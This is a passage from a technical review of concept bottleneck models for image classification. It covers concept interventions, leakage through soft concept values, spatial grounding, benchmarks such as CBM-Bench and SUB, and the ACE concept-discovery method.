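Choosing which concepts to correct by their uncertainty doesn't help when the model is confidently wrong. If the belly value had been 0.02, that rule would have put the belly last. Shin and colleagues also tried correcting the largest concept errors first. This worked extremely well, but it is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the true values. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) offers a partial substitute by adding a memory of past mistakes. The method compares each new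 image with them and either flags a likely error or reuses the earlier correction.

### Corrections that make the answer worse

Shin and colleagues found that some common practices make corrections increase the error. One is to enter 0 for any attribute that isn't visible. When they did this on bird pictures for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, the error rose to more than seven times its original level. If a black tern's wings are out of view, for example, entering 0 for black wings counts as evidence against the correct species.

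The majority vote on the bird labels causes a different problem. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones. A model trained on majority labels may recognise a white-bellied tern only if the user marks its underparts as black, which is false for that picture.

Accurate corrections to concepts can still make a right prediction wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports simulated interventions that raised accuracy on the birds from 76.5% to 83.2%. They fixed 61% of the wrong answers but made 10% of the right ones wrong. On ImageNet, those figures were 41% and under 3%. A control with shuffled concept labels indicated that the gains depended on what the concepts meant, not just on switching on more of them.

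### Interventions on ordinary networks

In 2024, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a way to intervene on a network without a bottleneck. It needs only the finished network and a small set of images with concept labels:

1. Choose a layer and train a probe q to predict the concepts from its activations z.
2. For a new image, take the user's concept values c′ and search for activations z′ that minimise λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). The first term penalises disagreement between the probe's reading and the user's values. The second keeps z′ close to the original activations, and λ sets the balance.
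3. Feed z′ into the remaining layers to get the new answer.

For a single concept and a linear probe, the shortest edit runs along the probe's concept vector, as in TCAV. In the TCAV example, the zebra score of photo D fell as its activations moved towards "striped", so correcting the concept to "striped" could make "zebra" less likely. A probe can find information about a concept even if the later layers don't use it sensibly.

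Laguna and colleagues therefore also fine-tune the later layers to give good answers from edited activations, while keeping the earlier layers the same. They define a model's intervenability as its average loss before an intervention minus its average loss afterwards.

On artificial data where the concepts contained everything relevant to the answer, corrections improved the original network's predictions, but much less than they improved a bottleneck model's. After fine-tuning, the network responded to corrections about as well as the bottleneck model, and as few as 50 labelled examples were enough for a useful effect. When the concept list was incomplete, the ordinary network was more accurate than the bottleneck model, and it remained so after fine-tuning. Laguna and colleagues also report that fine-tuned networks responded better than bottleneck models on chest x-rays. The method is therefore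 attractive when a good network already exists and the concept list has gaps. But a better answer doesn't prove that the edit changed only the intended concept. In a bottleneck model, this is guaranteed for the values that f receives.

### Benchmarks with known rules

With real images, it is hard to tell whether an intervention failed because of the model, the labels or a missing concept. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built artificial tasks in which they controlled all three. In the first, a model sorts pictures of robots into "Glorps" and "Drents" by body parts such as feet and knees. An ordinary network classifies 88% of the pictures correctly. The bottleneck's results depend on its concepts and on who corrects them.

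| Concepts in the bottleneck | No corrections | All corrected, perfectly | At most one corrected, by an 80%-accurate expert | All corrected, by the same expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 7 in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 88.6% | 86.0% |
| 12 that annotators would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| The same 12, labelled by a model | 71.9% | 53.6% | 57.6% | 52.3% |

The expert is simulated and gets each concept right 80% of the time. With the ideal concepts, one correction makes the bottleneck slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, but correcting every concept leaves it less accurate. The model presumably predicts many of the concepts better than the expert, so extra corrections introduce new mistakes.

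In the second row, the annotators' sample contained only six of the ten foot shapes. Four in ten test robots had feet of a shape missing from the sample, which no correction could describe, so the bottleneck performed worse than the ordinary network even with perfect corrections. In the third row, the training labels came from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. Perfect corrections then made the predictions much worse. Replacing the model's concept values with its own yes/no answers made them worse by about as much, which Skirzyński and colleagues attribute to leakage.

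Average accuracy is also a poor guide to who should correct the concepts. A language model and the simulated expert were both right about 80% of the time. But across the first two concept lists in the table, the language model's corrections achieved only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the expert's achieved 42%. With the ideal concepts alone, the language model's corrections made the bottleneck slightly less accurate. Its mistakes were concentrated on the knees, which the bottleneck also couldn't detect and which needed correcting most often.

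The second task is automation. A model checks computer-generated pictures of Sudoku boards, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks, and passes a board to a person when it is unsure. It has to be right on 99% of the boards it decides. At that standard, the ordinary network could decide only 2.6% of the boards, and the bottleneck 79.8%. When a person could check up to three concepts on each board passed on, the bottleneck decided 84.0%, and with all 27 checked, 88.5%. Because checking concepts is also work, the average share of concepts checked has to be subtracted from these figures. The work saved was then 79.8% with no checks, 81.9% with up to three and 74.5% with all 27. These averages varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that checking a few well-chosen concepts saves the most work. The task suits a bottleneck unusually well, since the 27 concepts determine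 the answer exactly.

### When real people make the corrections

People are often unsure whether a concept applies to an image. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people to give probabilities for the attributes of birds in photographs. On average, the probabilities were too low for unlikely attributes and too high for likely ones. Entering these probabilities into a model corrected some predictions and made others wrong, even when the researchers used a procedure designed to pick the most helpful question each time.

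A model can be trained to predict some concepts itself and hand others over to a person. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated annotators whose errors reflected the uncertainty recorded in the bird dataset. Handing concepts over to these annotators gave no advantage.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people change the concept values themselves. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with a bottleneck model as a second opinion. Seven of them made 93 interventions, but only 14 changed the model's answer. The concept values mostly became more accurate, but the model's diagnoses did not. The clinicians who intervened were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%, though a study of 12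 people could detect only a large difference. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. Seeing the model's concepts improved their play, but intervening brought no significant further gain.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test, described in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. They analysed the answers of 705 people, who either classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model's advice was right on eight. The models used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the sparrows.

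| Help from the model | Emails, people's accuracy | Sparrows, people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts, which people could change | 83% | 83% |

Letting people change the concepts helped them little more than only showing them the concepts. About a third of the people who had the option never used it. The others were more likely to change wrong values than correct ones. On the sparrows, people changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the correct ones. They were right on 88% of the sparrows for which they changed something and on 79% of the rest. On the emails, their accuracy was 82% when they changed something and 83% when they didn't.

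Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the sparrow result may partly reflect more motivated people choosing to intervene, although there was no such effect with the emails. They suggest that interventions help when the task is hard for the user but the concepts are easy to see. It is easier to agree on whether a bird has a striped chest than on whether an email conveys time pressure. The researchers also chose sparrow photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand, so users would probably do less well with an ordinary dataset.

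### Discovered concepts

There is much less evidence on correcting discovered concepts. An algorithm that finds a recurring patch doesn't supply the correct concept value for each image, so experiments can't use such values to simulate a person's corrections. A person would first have to decide what the patch represents and then whether a new image contains it.

The closest experiment is in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), where the classifier reads a caption of the image instead of the image. The researchers took test images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong and added the top-ranked discovered concept for the true class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on photographs of flowers. But choosing the concept required knowing the right answer, so the experiment shows that the classifier responds to an added concept, not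 whether a user could have found the correction. Bogani and colleagues point to work in which users revise faulty prototypes, the stored example patches of models like ProtoPNet, but note that most studies of concept-based explanations don't measure whether people and models make better decisions together.

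## Do labelled concepts mean what their labels say?

A concept value can match its label on almost every image and still mean something different. In leakage, the value contains information about the answer beyond what the label covers. In poor spatial grounding, the network computes the value from the wrong part of the image, for example by predicting the colour of a bird's tail from its head. Task accuracy and concept accuracy can be high in both cases, so researchers need other tests to find these problems.

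### How a probability can give away the answer

Suppose a model has to tell two species of snake apart using only the concept "head visible". The head is visible in every photograph, so the concept doesn't help distinguish the species. But if the builders train g and f jointly, g can learn to output 0.61 for species A and 0.64 for species B. f could then compute a score for species B as 200 × (ĉ − 0.625), where ĉ is g's output, and turn it into a probability with the sigmoid.

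| True species | Concept value | Head visible? | Score for B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | Yes | 200 × (−0.015) = −3 | 5% |
| B | 0.64 | Yes | 200 × 0.015 = 3 | 95% |

Both values are above 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%. The species accuracy is also 100%, although the concept can't distinguish the species. A person reading the explanation learns only that a head is probably visible. A hard bottleneck would round both values to 1, and f would do no better than chance. A stronger concept loss pushes both values towards 1, but 0.96 and 0.99 would encode the species just as well.

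In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn As Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found this kind of leakage in Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray models. They retrained the models with only one of the ten clinical readings at a time, and compared the results with how well the radiologists' true reading predicts the grade by itself. The figures are typical errors in the predicted grade.

| Source of the concept values | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
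|---|---|---|
| True readings | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

The joint model graded knees almost as well with one reading as with all ten, and much better than the true reading allows. Most of the information it used to predict the grade therefore came through the concept value but was not part of the concept. The other two training schemes stayed close to the true readings because their g is trained without the grade.

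But leakage doesn't require joint training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data in which the concept labels contain no information about the class. Soft bottlenecks still classified most examples correctly, while hard ones fell to chance, about 50%. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffled the concept labels of small photographs before training. Hard bottlenecks stayed at or near chance. A "label-free" bottleneck, which takes its concepts from a language model and scores them with a vision-language model, remained almost as accurate as before the shuffle. Its accuracy therefore isn't evidence that its answers depend on what the concepts mean.

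Two models can score the same on the usual measures but differ greatly in leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two soft bottlenecks on computer-generated pictures of shapes, with concept weights λ of 0.1 and 0.01. Both got every concept and every answer right. When the researchers replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, the model with λ = 0.1 still got every answer right, but the other's accuracy fell by 67 percentage points.

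### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with a concepts-task leakage score, or CTL. For concept i it is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] ÷ H(y)).

Here H(y) is the entropy of the answer, the average number of bits needed to identify it. I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. The score is how much more information the predicted value gives about the answer than the true label does, as a fraction of H(y). If the two snake species are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. The true label gives 0 bits and the predicted value gives 1, so the CTL is 1, the maximum. A model's overall score is the average over its concepts.

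Parisini and colleagues compared the score with the accuracy that models lose when given true concept values. Across eight datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.49 on skin images to 0.84 on artificial shapes. They used this score and a second one, which measures the information concepts carry about each other, to look for causes of leakage. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear f for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9, because g then encodes the combinations of concepts that f can't represent in the concept values. Choosing a linear f for its easily read weights can therefore increase leakage. A larger λ reduced leakage, but never to zero.

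Their medical example shows why an incomplete list of concepts is dangerous. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the value for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that value would then unknowingly overwrite the information about spread.

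### Looking at the wrong part of the image

Margeloiu and colleagues also drew heatmaps for individual bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the legs. This happened with joint and independent training and with several kinds of heatmap. But heatmaps can mislead, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing heatmap methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

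*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) covers parts of the picture instead of using heatmaps. If a model bases "tail colour" on the tail, covering the tail should change the predicted value, and covering an unrelated part should not. On CUB, covering the relevant part changed the value by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one picture with the tail blacked out, the model still predicted the tail's colour. The difference was larger on COCO (0.144 against 0.095), a collection of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects such as bowls.

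Raman and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a network may ignore the relevant part. Suppose it can already recognise some concepts perfectly and has to predict another one, such as "black tail". Suppose also that s clues among the known concepts each predict the tail correctly with probability at least 1 − α, and that each clue appears in at least a share β of the images. Then a predictor that never uses the tail can have an error of at most

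α + (1 − β)ˢ.

With ten clues that are 95% reliable and each appear in 30% of images, this comes to 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.08. The second term is the chance that no clue is present, assuming the clues occur independently. So when concepts are strongly correlated in the training data, training does little to make the network use the tail. Consistent with this, Raman and colleagues found that concept values depended less on other features when the training images contained more different combinations of concepts.

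Correlation is only part of the explanation. The researchers also made pictures of squares and triangles in which each shape was independent of the others. Seven-layer networks learned to recognise every shape perfectly, but the researchers could still move a shape's predicted value by more than 0.9 by searching for the most damaging change to the pixels outside its region. Such changes look nothing like ordinary pictures, so this test shows that distant pixels can affect the prediction, but not that they usually do.

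### Six models on three datasets

Most of these experiments tested one problem at a time, on different models. CBM-Bench, by Alshami and colleagues, runs the same tests on six bottleneck models with labelled concepts. Besides leakage and grounding, it measures purity, which is how closely each true concept corresponds to a single predicted value. All six models use a ResNet-50, and the results are averages over three training runs. A separate part of the benchmark covers discovered concepts.

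The datasets are CUB, PartImageNet and Pascal-Part. In the last two, the concepts are visible parts. PartImageNet has 24,067 images of 158 classes, with 40 parts such as "snake head" and "car body". The version of Pascal-Part used here has 4,737 images of single objects from 20 classes, with 89 parts. Both PartImageNet and Pascal-Part mark the outline of each part, so researchers can check which regions of an image a model uses.

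Three of the models have soft bottlenecks and three have hard ones. The table gives their task accuracy.

| Model | What f receives for each concept | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 73% | 77% | 89% |
| Basic CBM | A probability | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | A vector | 73% | 75% | 81% |
| Minimal CBM | A score, with noise in training | 74% | 72% | 83% |
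| Autoregressive CBM | Yes or no | 72% | 9% | 58% |
| Stochastic CBM, amortised | Yes or no | 73% | 10% | 70% |
| Stochastic CBM, global | Yes or no | 73% | 10% | 52% |

Concept accuracy was between 95% and 99%, except for the minimal CBM, which reached only 72% on CUB and 77% on Pascal-Part. Hard and soft models were about equally accurate on the bird dataset, but hard models did far worse on the part datasets.

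### Birds with one attribute swapped

If a network has learned what a yellow crown looks like, it should recognise one on a blue jay, even though real blue jays have blue crowns. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) built a test from generated images of such birds. Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when prompted for one with a yellow crown, so the researchers generated two pictures in parallel, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that could easily have a yellow crown. The generator starts with random noise and removes it in steps. The researchers averaged the two pictures' updates in the early steps, wherever the updates were similar, and let the pictures develop separately after that.

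A second model then checked whether the new attribute was visible, and the researchers kept the best 50 of every 500 pictures. Human annotators checked a sample, and the researchers dropped combinations that often failed. The finished test has 38,400 pictures covering 768 combinations of 33 species and 32 attributes.

SUB gives two scores. S⁺ is the share of pictures in which the model reports the new attribute, and S⁻ is the share in which it correctly doesn't report the old one. S⁺ is easier to compare with 100% − S⁻, the share in which the model still reports the old attribute.

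| Who or what judged the pictures | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old attribute |
|---|---|---|
| People (Bader and colleagues) | 94% | 3% |
| Independent CBM (Bader and colleagues) | 41% | 48% |
| Joint CBM (Bader and colleagues) | 34% | 46% |
| CEM (Bader and colleagues) | 46% | 13% |
| Six CBM-Bench models (Alshami and colleagues) | 28–34% | 39–50% |

Both teams point out that every model's S⁺ is below the 50% that coin flips would achieve. That comparison is a little unfair, because a model that rarely reports any attribute would also score below 50%. But rarely reporting attributes can't explain why, on average, all six CBM-Bench models reported the old attribute more often than the new one. Bader and colleagues conclude that models memorise a list of attributes for each species and output it when they recognise the species.

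The pictures are artificial, and networks trained on photographs may handle them badly for other reasons. People had no such trouble, though their task was easier because they chose from the options for one body part. The CEM results also differ considerably between teams. In CBM-Bench, the CEM still reported the old attribute 48% of the time, so the score depends on details of training as well as the type of model.

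### How far the bird labels are to blame

CUB's uniform species labels encourage this kind of memorisation, and they are often wrong for individual pictures. Bader and colleagues checked the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual CUB list. When the species label marked an attribute as present, the worker who labelled the picture agreed in only 57.5% of cases. Saralajew and colleagues found 82% agreement over all attributes, but most of those are absent and easy to agree on.

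Bader and colleagues therefore also trained models on the workers' labels for individual pictures.

| Model | Labels used in training | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | Same for the whole species | 41% | 48% |
| Independent CBM | Individual pictures | 33% | 26% |
| Joint CBM | Same for the whole species | 34% | 46% |
| Joint CBM | Individual pictures | 27% | 33% |

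Models trained with individual labels predicted the old attribute much less often, so the uniform labels cause much of the memorisation. But these models were also worse at recognising the new attribute, which may be because individual labels are too noisy to learn it from. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that results on CUB can't show that bottlenecks are incapable of using the right features, and that researchers should test them on data where a label means the concept is visible.

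The knee x-rays and the part datasets have labels for individual images. Margeloiu and colleagues still found severe leakage on the x-rays. The part datasets allow a similar check on grounding.

### How much of the evidence falls on the right part

Alshami and colleagues made heatmaps for each concept and calculated the share of the positive values that falls inside the annotated region. If the positive values add up to 50 and those inside the region add up to 20, the score is 40%. They did this with three kinds of heatmap. The table shows the range of scores across the six models and the average size of a part, calculated from the sizes they list.

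| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × Gradient | Average part, share of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% | – |
| PartImageNet | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% | 7% |
| Pascal-Part | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% | 5% |

A heatmap spread evenly over the picture would score about 7% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part. The models score somewhat higher on PartImageNet and barely higher on Pascal-Part. For CUB, the benchmark lists the sizes of whole birds but not of their parts. If the CUB scores were measured against whole-bird outlines, the target was larger, and the higher scores are little evidence of whether "leg colour" comes from the legs.

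The heatmaps may be part of the problem. Grad-CAM's map is as coarse as the layer it uses, and the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has only 49 cells. Each cell covers 2% of the picture, while an eye in Pascal-Part covers about 0.3%, so even a network that relies only on the eye would get a low score. But Input × Gradient works on single pixels, and its scores are no better. Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient also produce essentially unrelated rankings of the models on CUB (correlation −0.03). The scores support the conclusion that grounding is weak on small parts, but they are a poor basis for choosing between models.

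### Purity

Alshami and colleagues compare each true concept with every predicted value using the variation of information (VI), the total number of bits needed to recover each from the other. They convert VI to an agreement score, 1 ÷ (1 + VI). Purity is the gap between the best and second-best agreement scores, averaged over concepts. For a concept present in half the images, a perfect yes/no prediction has a VI of 0 and an agreement score of 1. An unrelated prediction that is also positive half the time has a VI of 2 bits and a score of 1/3. If one prediction is perfect and the rest are unrelated, the purity for that concept is 0.67.

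Hard models had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets, which fits the leakage results. But the formula penalizes soft values, because any variation beyond yes and no increases VI, even if it only reflects how clearly a part is visible. Purity was also lower on the part datasets, where parts of the same object tend to appear together, so even perfect predictions would overlap.

### What the soft scores carry on PartImageNet

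The benchmark's clearest evidence of leakage comes from PartImageNet. Alshami and colleagues trained a classifier on the true yes/no labels for all 40 parts, and it identified the class only about 12% of the time. The part labels belong to 11 broad groups, such as quadrupeds, snakes, cars and bottles. If the 158 classes were equally common, guessing from the group alone would be right about 7% of the time (11/158). Knowing which parts are visible helps a little, but it can't distinguish two kinds of snake when both show a head and a body.

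The hard models reached 9–10% accuracy, close to the 12% that perfect yes/no concepts give. The soft models used the same 40 concepts, which they predicted with 98–99% accuracy, but they reached 71–75%, only slightly below the ordinary network. Most of that 71–75% must therefore come from differences between concept values that the labels treat as the same.

Some of these differences may have a reasonable meaning. A value of 0.97 instead of 0.99 for "snake head" might mean that grass hides part of the head. It might also mean that the snake is of a particular species, and a person reading the explanation can't tell which. If someone replaced all 40 of the basic CBM's probabilities with the correct zeros and ones, f would receive only the information in the labels, and its accuracy could hardly exceed 12%.

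The CTL scores don't show how serious this is. They are higher for soft models than for hard ones, and higher on the part datasets than on the birds. Alshami and colleagues nevertheless suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy limits leakage in soft models. That is hard to reconcile with a gap of about 60 points on a dataset where concept accuracy is 98–99%.

The CTL can miss much of the leakage because it is calculated for each concept separately and then averaged. Identifying one of 158 equally common classes takes 7.3 bits. If each of the 40 soft values carries 0.15 bits more about the class than its label does, without overlap, together they add 6 bits, most of what f needs, but the CTL is only 0.15 ÷ 7.3, or 0.02. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses I(y; ĉ | c), the information that all the soft values together add about the answer once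 the yes/no values are known, which would count all of this leakage. This measure is harder to estimate with many concepts, but a simpler check is to compare the model's accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the true labels.

### What hard bottlenecks cost

Passing on only yes or no for each concept removes the small differences between soft values that a model can use as a code. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that yes/no values can in principle still leak information through concepts unrelated to the task. Eight such concepts could distinguish 256 classes if training allowed the model to use them as a code. But in CBM-Bench, the hard models' CTL was close to zero.

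The simplest hard bottleneck predicts each concept separately, and it loses accuracy partly because g and f can't adapt to each other. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes two additions that Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022. One is to predict concepts in sequence, so that each prediction takes the earlier yes/no values into account:

p(c₁, c₂ | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁).

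Suppose the model gives "red belly" a probability of 60%, and "black wings" a probability of 90% if the belly is red and 20% if it isn't. It then draws complete sets of yes/no values, in which red bellies and black wings usually occur together, and averages f's outputs for them. CBM-Bench uses 100 draws per image. Correcting the value for "red belly" can also update the one for "black wings". Computing the concepts in sequence is slow, which the stochastic CBMs avoid by learning directly how the concepts vary together.

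Modelling these relationships can't supply missing concepts, as PartImageNet shows. On Pascal-Part, which has 89 concepts for only 20 classes, the hard models still lost 19 to 37 points compared with the ordinary network. Alshami and colleagues report no result from true labels on Pascal-Part, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from missing concepts. They also mention that hard models are difficult to train.

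Havasi and colleagues also add a side channel, a set of extra unlabelled yes/no values that can carry information the concepts leave out. It raises accuracy, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that it makes the model less interpretable and less responsive to corrections.

Alshami and colleagues combine three of their measures into an "intervention risk", CTL + (1 − grounding score) + (1 − purity), where lower is better. Soft models are generally more accurate but have a higher risk. This rough summary gives equal weight to three imperfect measures and doesn't test what happens when someone corrects a concept. On PartImageNet, the hard models have a low risk but would still misclassify nearly nine in ten images even if every concept were corrected perfectly.

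### Concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept more room instead of less. From the image, the model computes two vectors per concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a probability ĉ. It passes on the mixture

ĉ × v⁺ + (1 − ĉ) × v⁻.

If v⁺ is (2, 1), v⁻ is (0, −1) and ĉ is 0.9, then f receives (1.8, 0.8). A person who confirms the concept sets ĉ to 1, and f receives (2, 1). Training randomly replaces some probabilities with the true values so that f learns to respond to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero reported accuracy at least as good as that of ordinary networks, and larger gains from corrections than in standard bottlenecks.

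However, nothing confines the vectors to their concepts. The labels supervise only the probability, while f uses the vectors, which can contain any information from the image. Parisini and colleagues point out that on CUB these models remain about as accurate when 90% of the concepts are removed. A CTL score computed from the probabilities would not measure this extra information, because it is in the vectors. CBM-Bench also removed concepts one by one, starting with the most useful. Averaged over all the removals, the CEM still got 47% of the birds right, against 7–11% for the other models. The vectors of less relevant concepts evidently contained enough information to identify many of the species.

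Even the good response to corrections may be partly an artefact. On CUB and one artificial dataset, but not on three other datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that the vector matching the true label contained more information about the answer than the other vector did. A correct intervention always selects the matching vector, so it can improve the answer by giving f a more informative vector, whatever f has learned about the concept.

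### Noise and a penalty

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) introduces the minimal CBM, which keeps one number per concept but penalises information in that number that the concept doesn't account for. In the CBM-Bench version, training pulls each number towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the snake example, the probabilities of 0.61 and 0.64 correspond to logits of 0.45 and 0.58, so noise of that size would hide the difference almost completely.

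In CBM-Bench, the minimal CBM had the highest task accuracy of the six models on CUB and Pascal-Part, but by far the lowest concept accuracy. Its 72% concept accuracy on CUB is weak because most attributes are absent from most birds, so a model can score well by rarely predicting them. One of Bader and colleagues' models hardly ever predicted the new attribute in SUB, yet it scored 79% on the ordinary CUB labels. The minimal CBM also still leaked on PartImageNet, where it reached 72% task accuracy with concepts that support only 12%. Forty noisy concept values can together identify a class even when each reveals only a little. A stronger penalty might work better, but on this dataset removing the leakage completely would lower accuracy to about the level of the hard models.

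### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that builders should allow some leakage, because concept lists are almost always incomplete and people won't use an inaccurate model. To keep the extra information from interfering with corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values.

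In one test on CUB with only 22 concepts, an independent bottleneck got 47.6% of the species right, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled numbers got 73.3%. The second model had similar concept accuracy and responded better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest final-layer weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two training runs of the independent model. When the second model was trained without its extra loss term, only 2.0 were the same.

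This is good evidence that a leaky model can still respond sensibly to its labelled concepts, but weaker evidence that those concepts explain its answers, since 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The extra numbers raise accuracy by 26 points, and for the answers that depend on them, the 22 concepts are at best a partial explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but replies that a non-leaky model with the same list can't explain any more and is wrong more often. That argument is reasonable when accuracy matters most, but less convincing for the doctor with the biopsy, who needs to know when a recommendation depends on something that isn't on the list.

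## How are concepts found by grouping image patches?

TCAV tests only the concepts that a user thinks of, so it can't reveal that a network relies on something else. Ghorbani and colleagues accept that this works when the user knows the relevant concepts and has the resources to find examples of them. But there is no limit to the number of concepts a user could test, and in some fields it isn't clear what to test. People also choose concepts they expect to matter, so someone who assumes that a network recognises basketball photographs by the ball won't collect pictures of sports jerseys to test.

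ACE cuts photographs of one class into patches, groups the patches that produce similar activations, and calculates a TCAV score for each group. The user looks at the groups and decides what they show only after these steps.

### What a discovered concept should be like

ACE is designed to find concepts that are meaningful, coherent and important for predicting the class, the three requirements set by Ghorbani and colleagues. To meet the first two, it divides images into patches with a segmentation algorithm and groups similar patches with a clustering algorithm. It uses TCAV to measure importance.

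A reviewer of Ghorbani and colleagues' paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS called these requirements "ill-defined". The reviewer pointed out that cars are a meaningful concept but can look very different from one another. ACE groups patches by resemblance, so it can split what a person would consider one concept. For example, it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or ACE should have merged them.

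### From 50 photographs to a ranked list

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to an Inception-V3 network trained on ImageNet. For the class "police van", the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take 50 training photographs of police vans. This number was enough because the relevant concepts tend to recur in most pictures of a class.
2. Divide each photograph into about 15 segments, then separately into about 50 and about 80. The segmentation algorithm, SLIC, joins neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so the segments have irregular outlines. The small ones tend to capture colours and textures, and the large ones capture parts or whole objects.
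3. Turn each segment into a picture that the network can accept, by filling the area around it with grey and stretching the result to the full input size.
4. Run each picture through the network and record its activations at "mixed_8", a late layer.
5. Sort the segments into 25 clusters by the distance between their activations.
6. Keep the 40 segments nearest to the centre of each cluster, and drop clusters that are too small or come from too few photographs.
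7. Calculate a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the example pictures of the concept, and rank the clusters by score.

The clustering method in step 5 is k-means. It starts with 25 provisional centres, assigns each segment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. Suppose the layer had only two activations and k-means had settled on three centres, at (6, 1), (1, 6) and (1, 1). A person would see that they correspond to tyres, lettering and asphalt, but the algorithm only numbers them. It would sort five segments like this:

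| Segment | Activations | Distance to tyre centre | Distance to lettering centre | Distance to asphalt centre | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front tyre | (5, 1) | 1.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 | Tyre |
| "POLICE" on a door | (1, 7) | 7.8 | 1.0 | 6.0 | Lettering |
| Road | (2, 1) | 4.0 | 5.1 | 1.0 | Asphalt |
| Grass | (3, 3) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 | Asphalt |
| Tyre and some lettering | (4, 3) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | Tyre |

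The grass joins the asphalt only because no other centre is closer. At a distance of 2.8, it is a poor example of asphalt, so step 6 would probably remove it. If one photograph contained a lot of grass, its grass segments might form their own cluster. ACE would then drop that cluster, because grass from a single photograph isn't a common feature of police vans.

ACE keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. (These counts must refer to the cluster before ACE trims it to 40 segments.) Asphalt qualifies easily because almost every picture of a police van includes a road.

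The TCAV scores then show which of the common concepts affect the model's answer. Tyres and the police lettering ranked among the most important concepts for "police van", while asphalt was not important.

### Jerseys and basketballs

For many of the 100 ImageNet classes that Ghorbani and colleagues studied, the top concepts were the ones a person would expect. For basketball, however, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training photographs of the class and found a jersey in 48, so a network could learn to recognise most of these pictures from the clothing.

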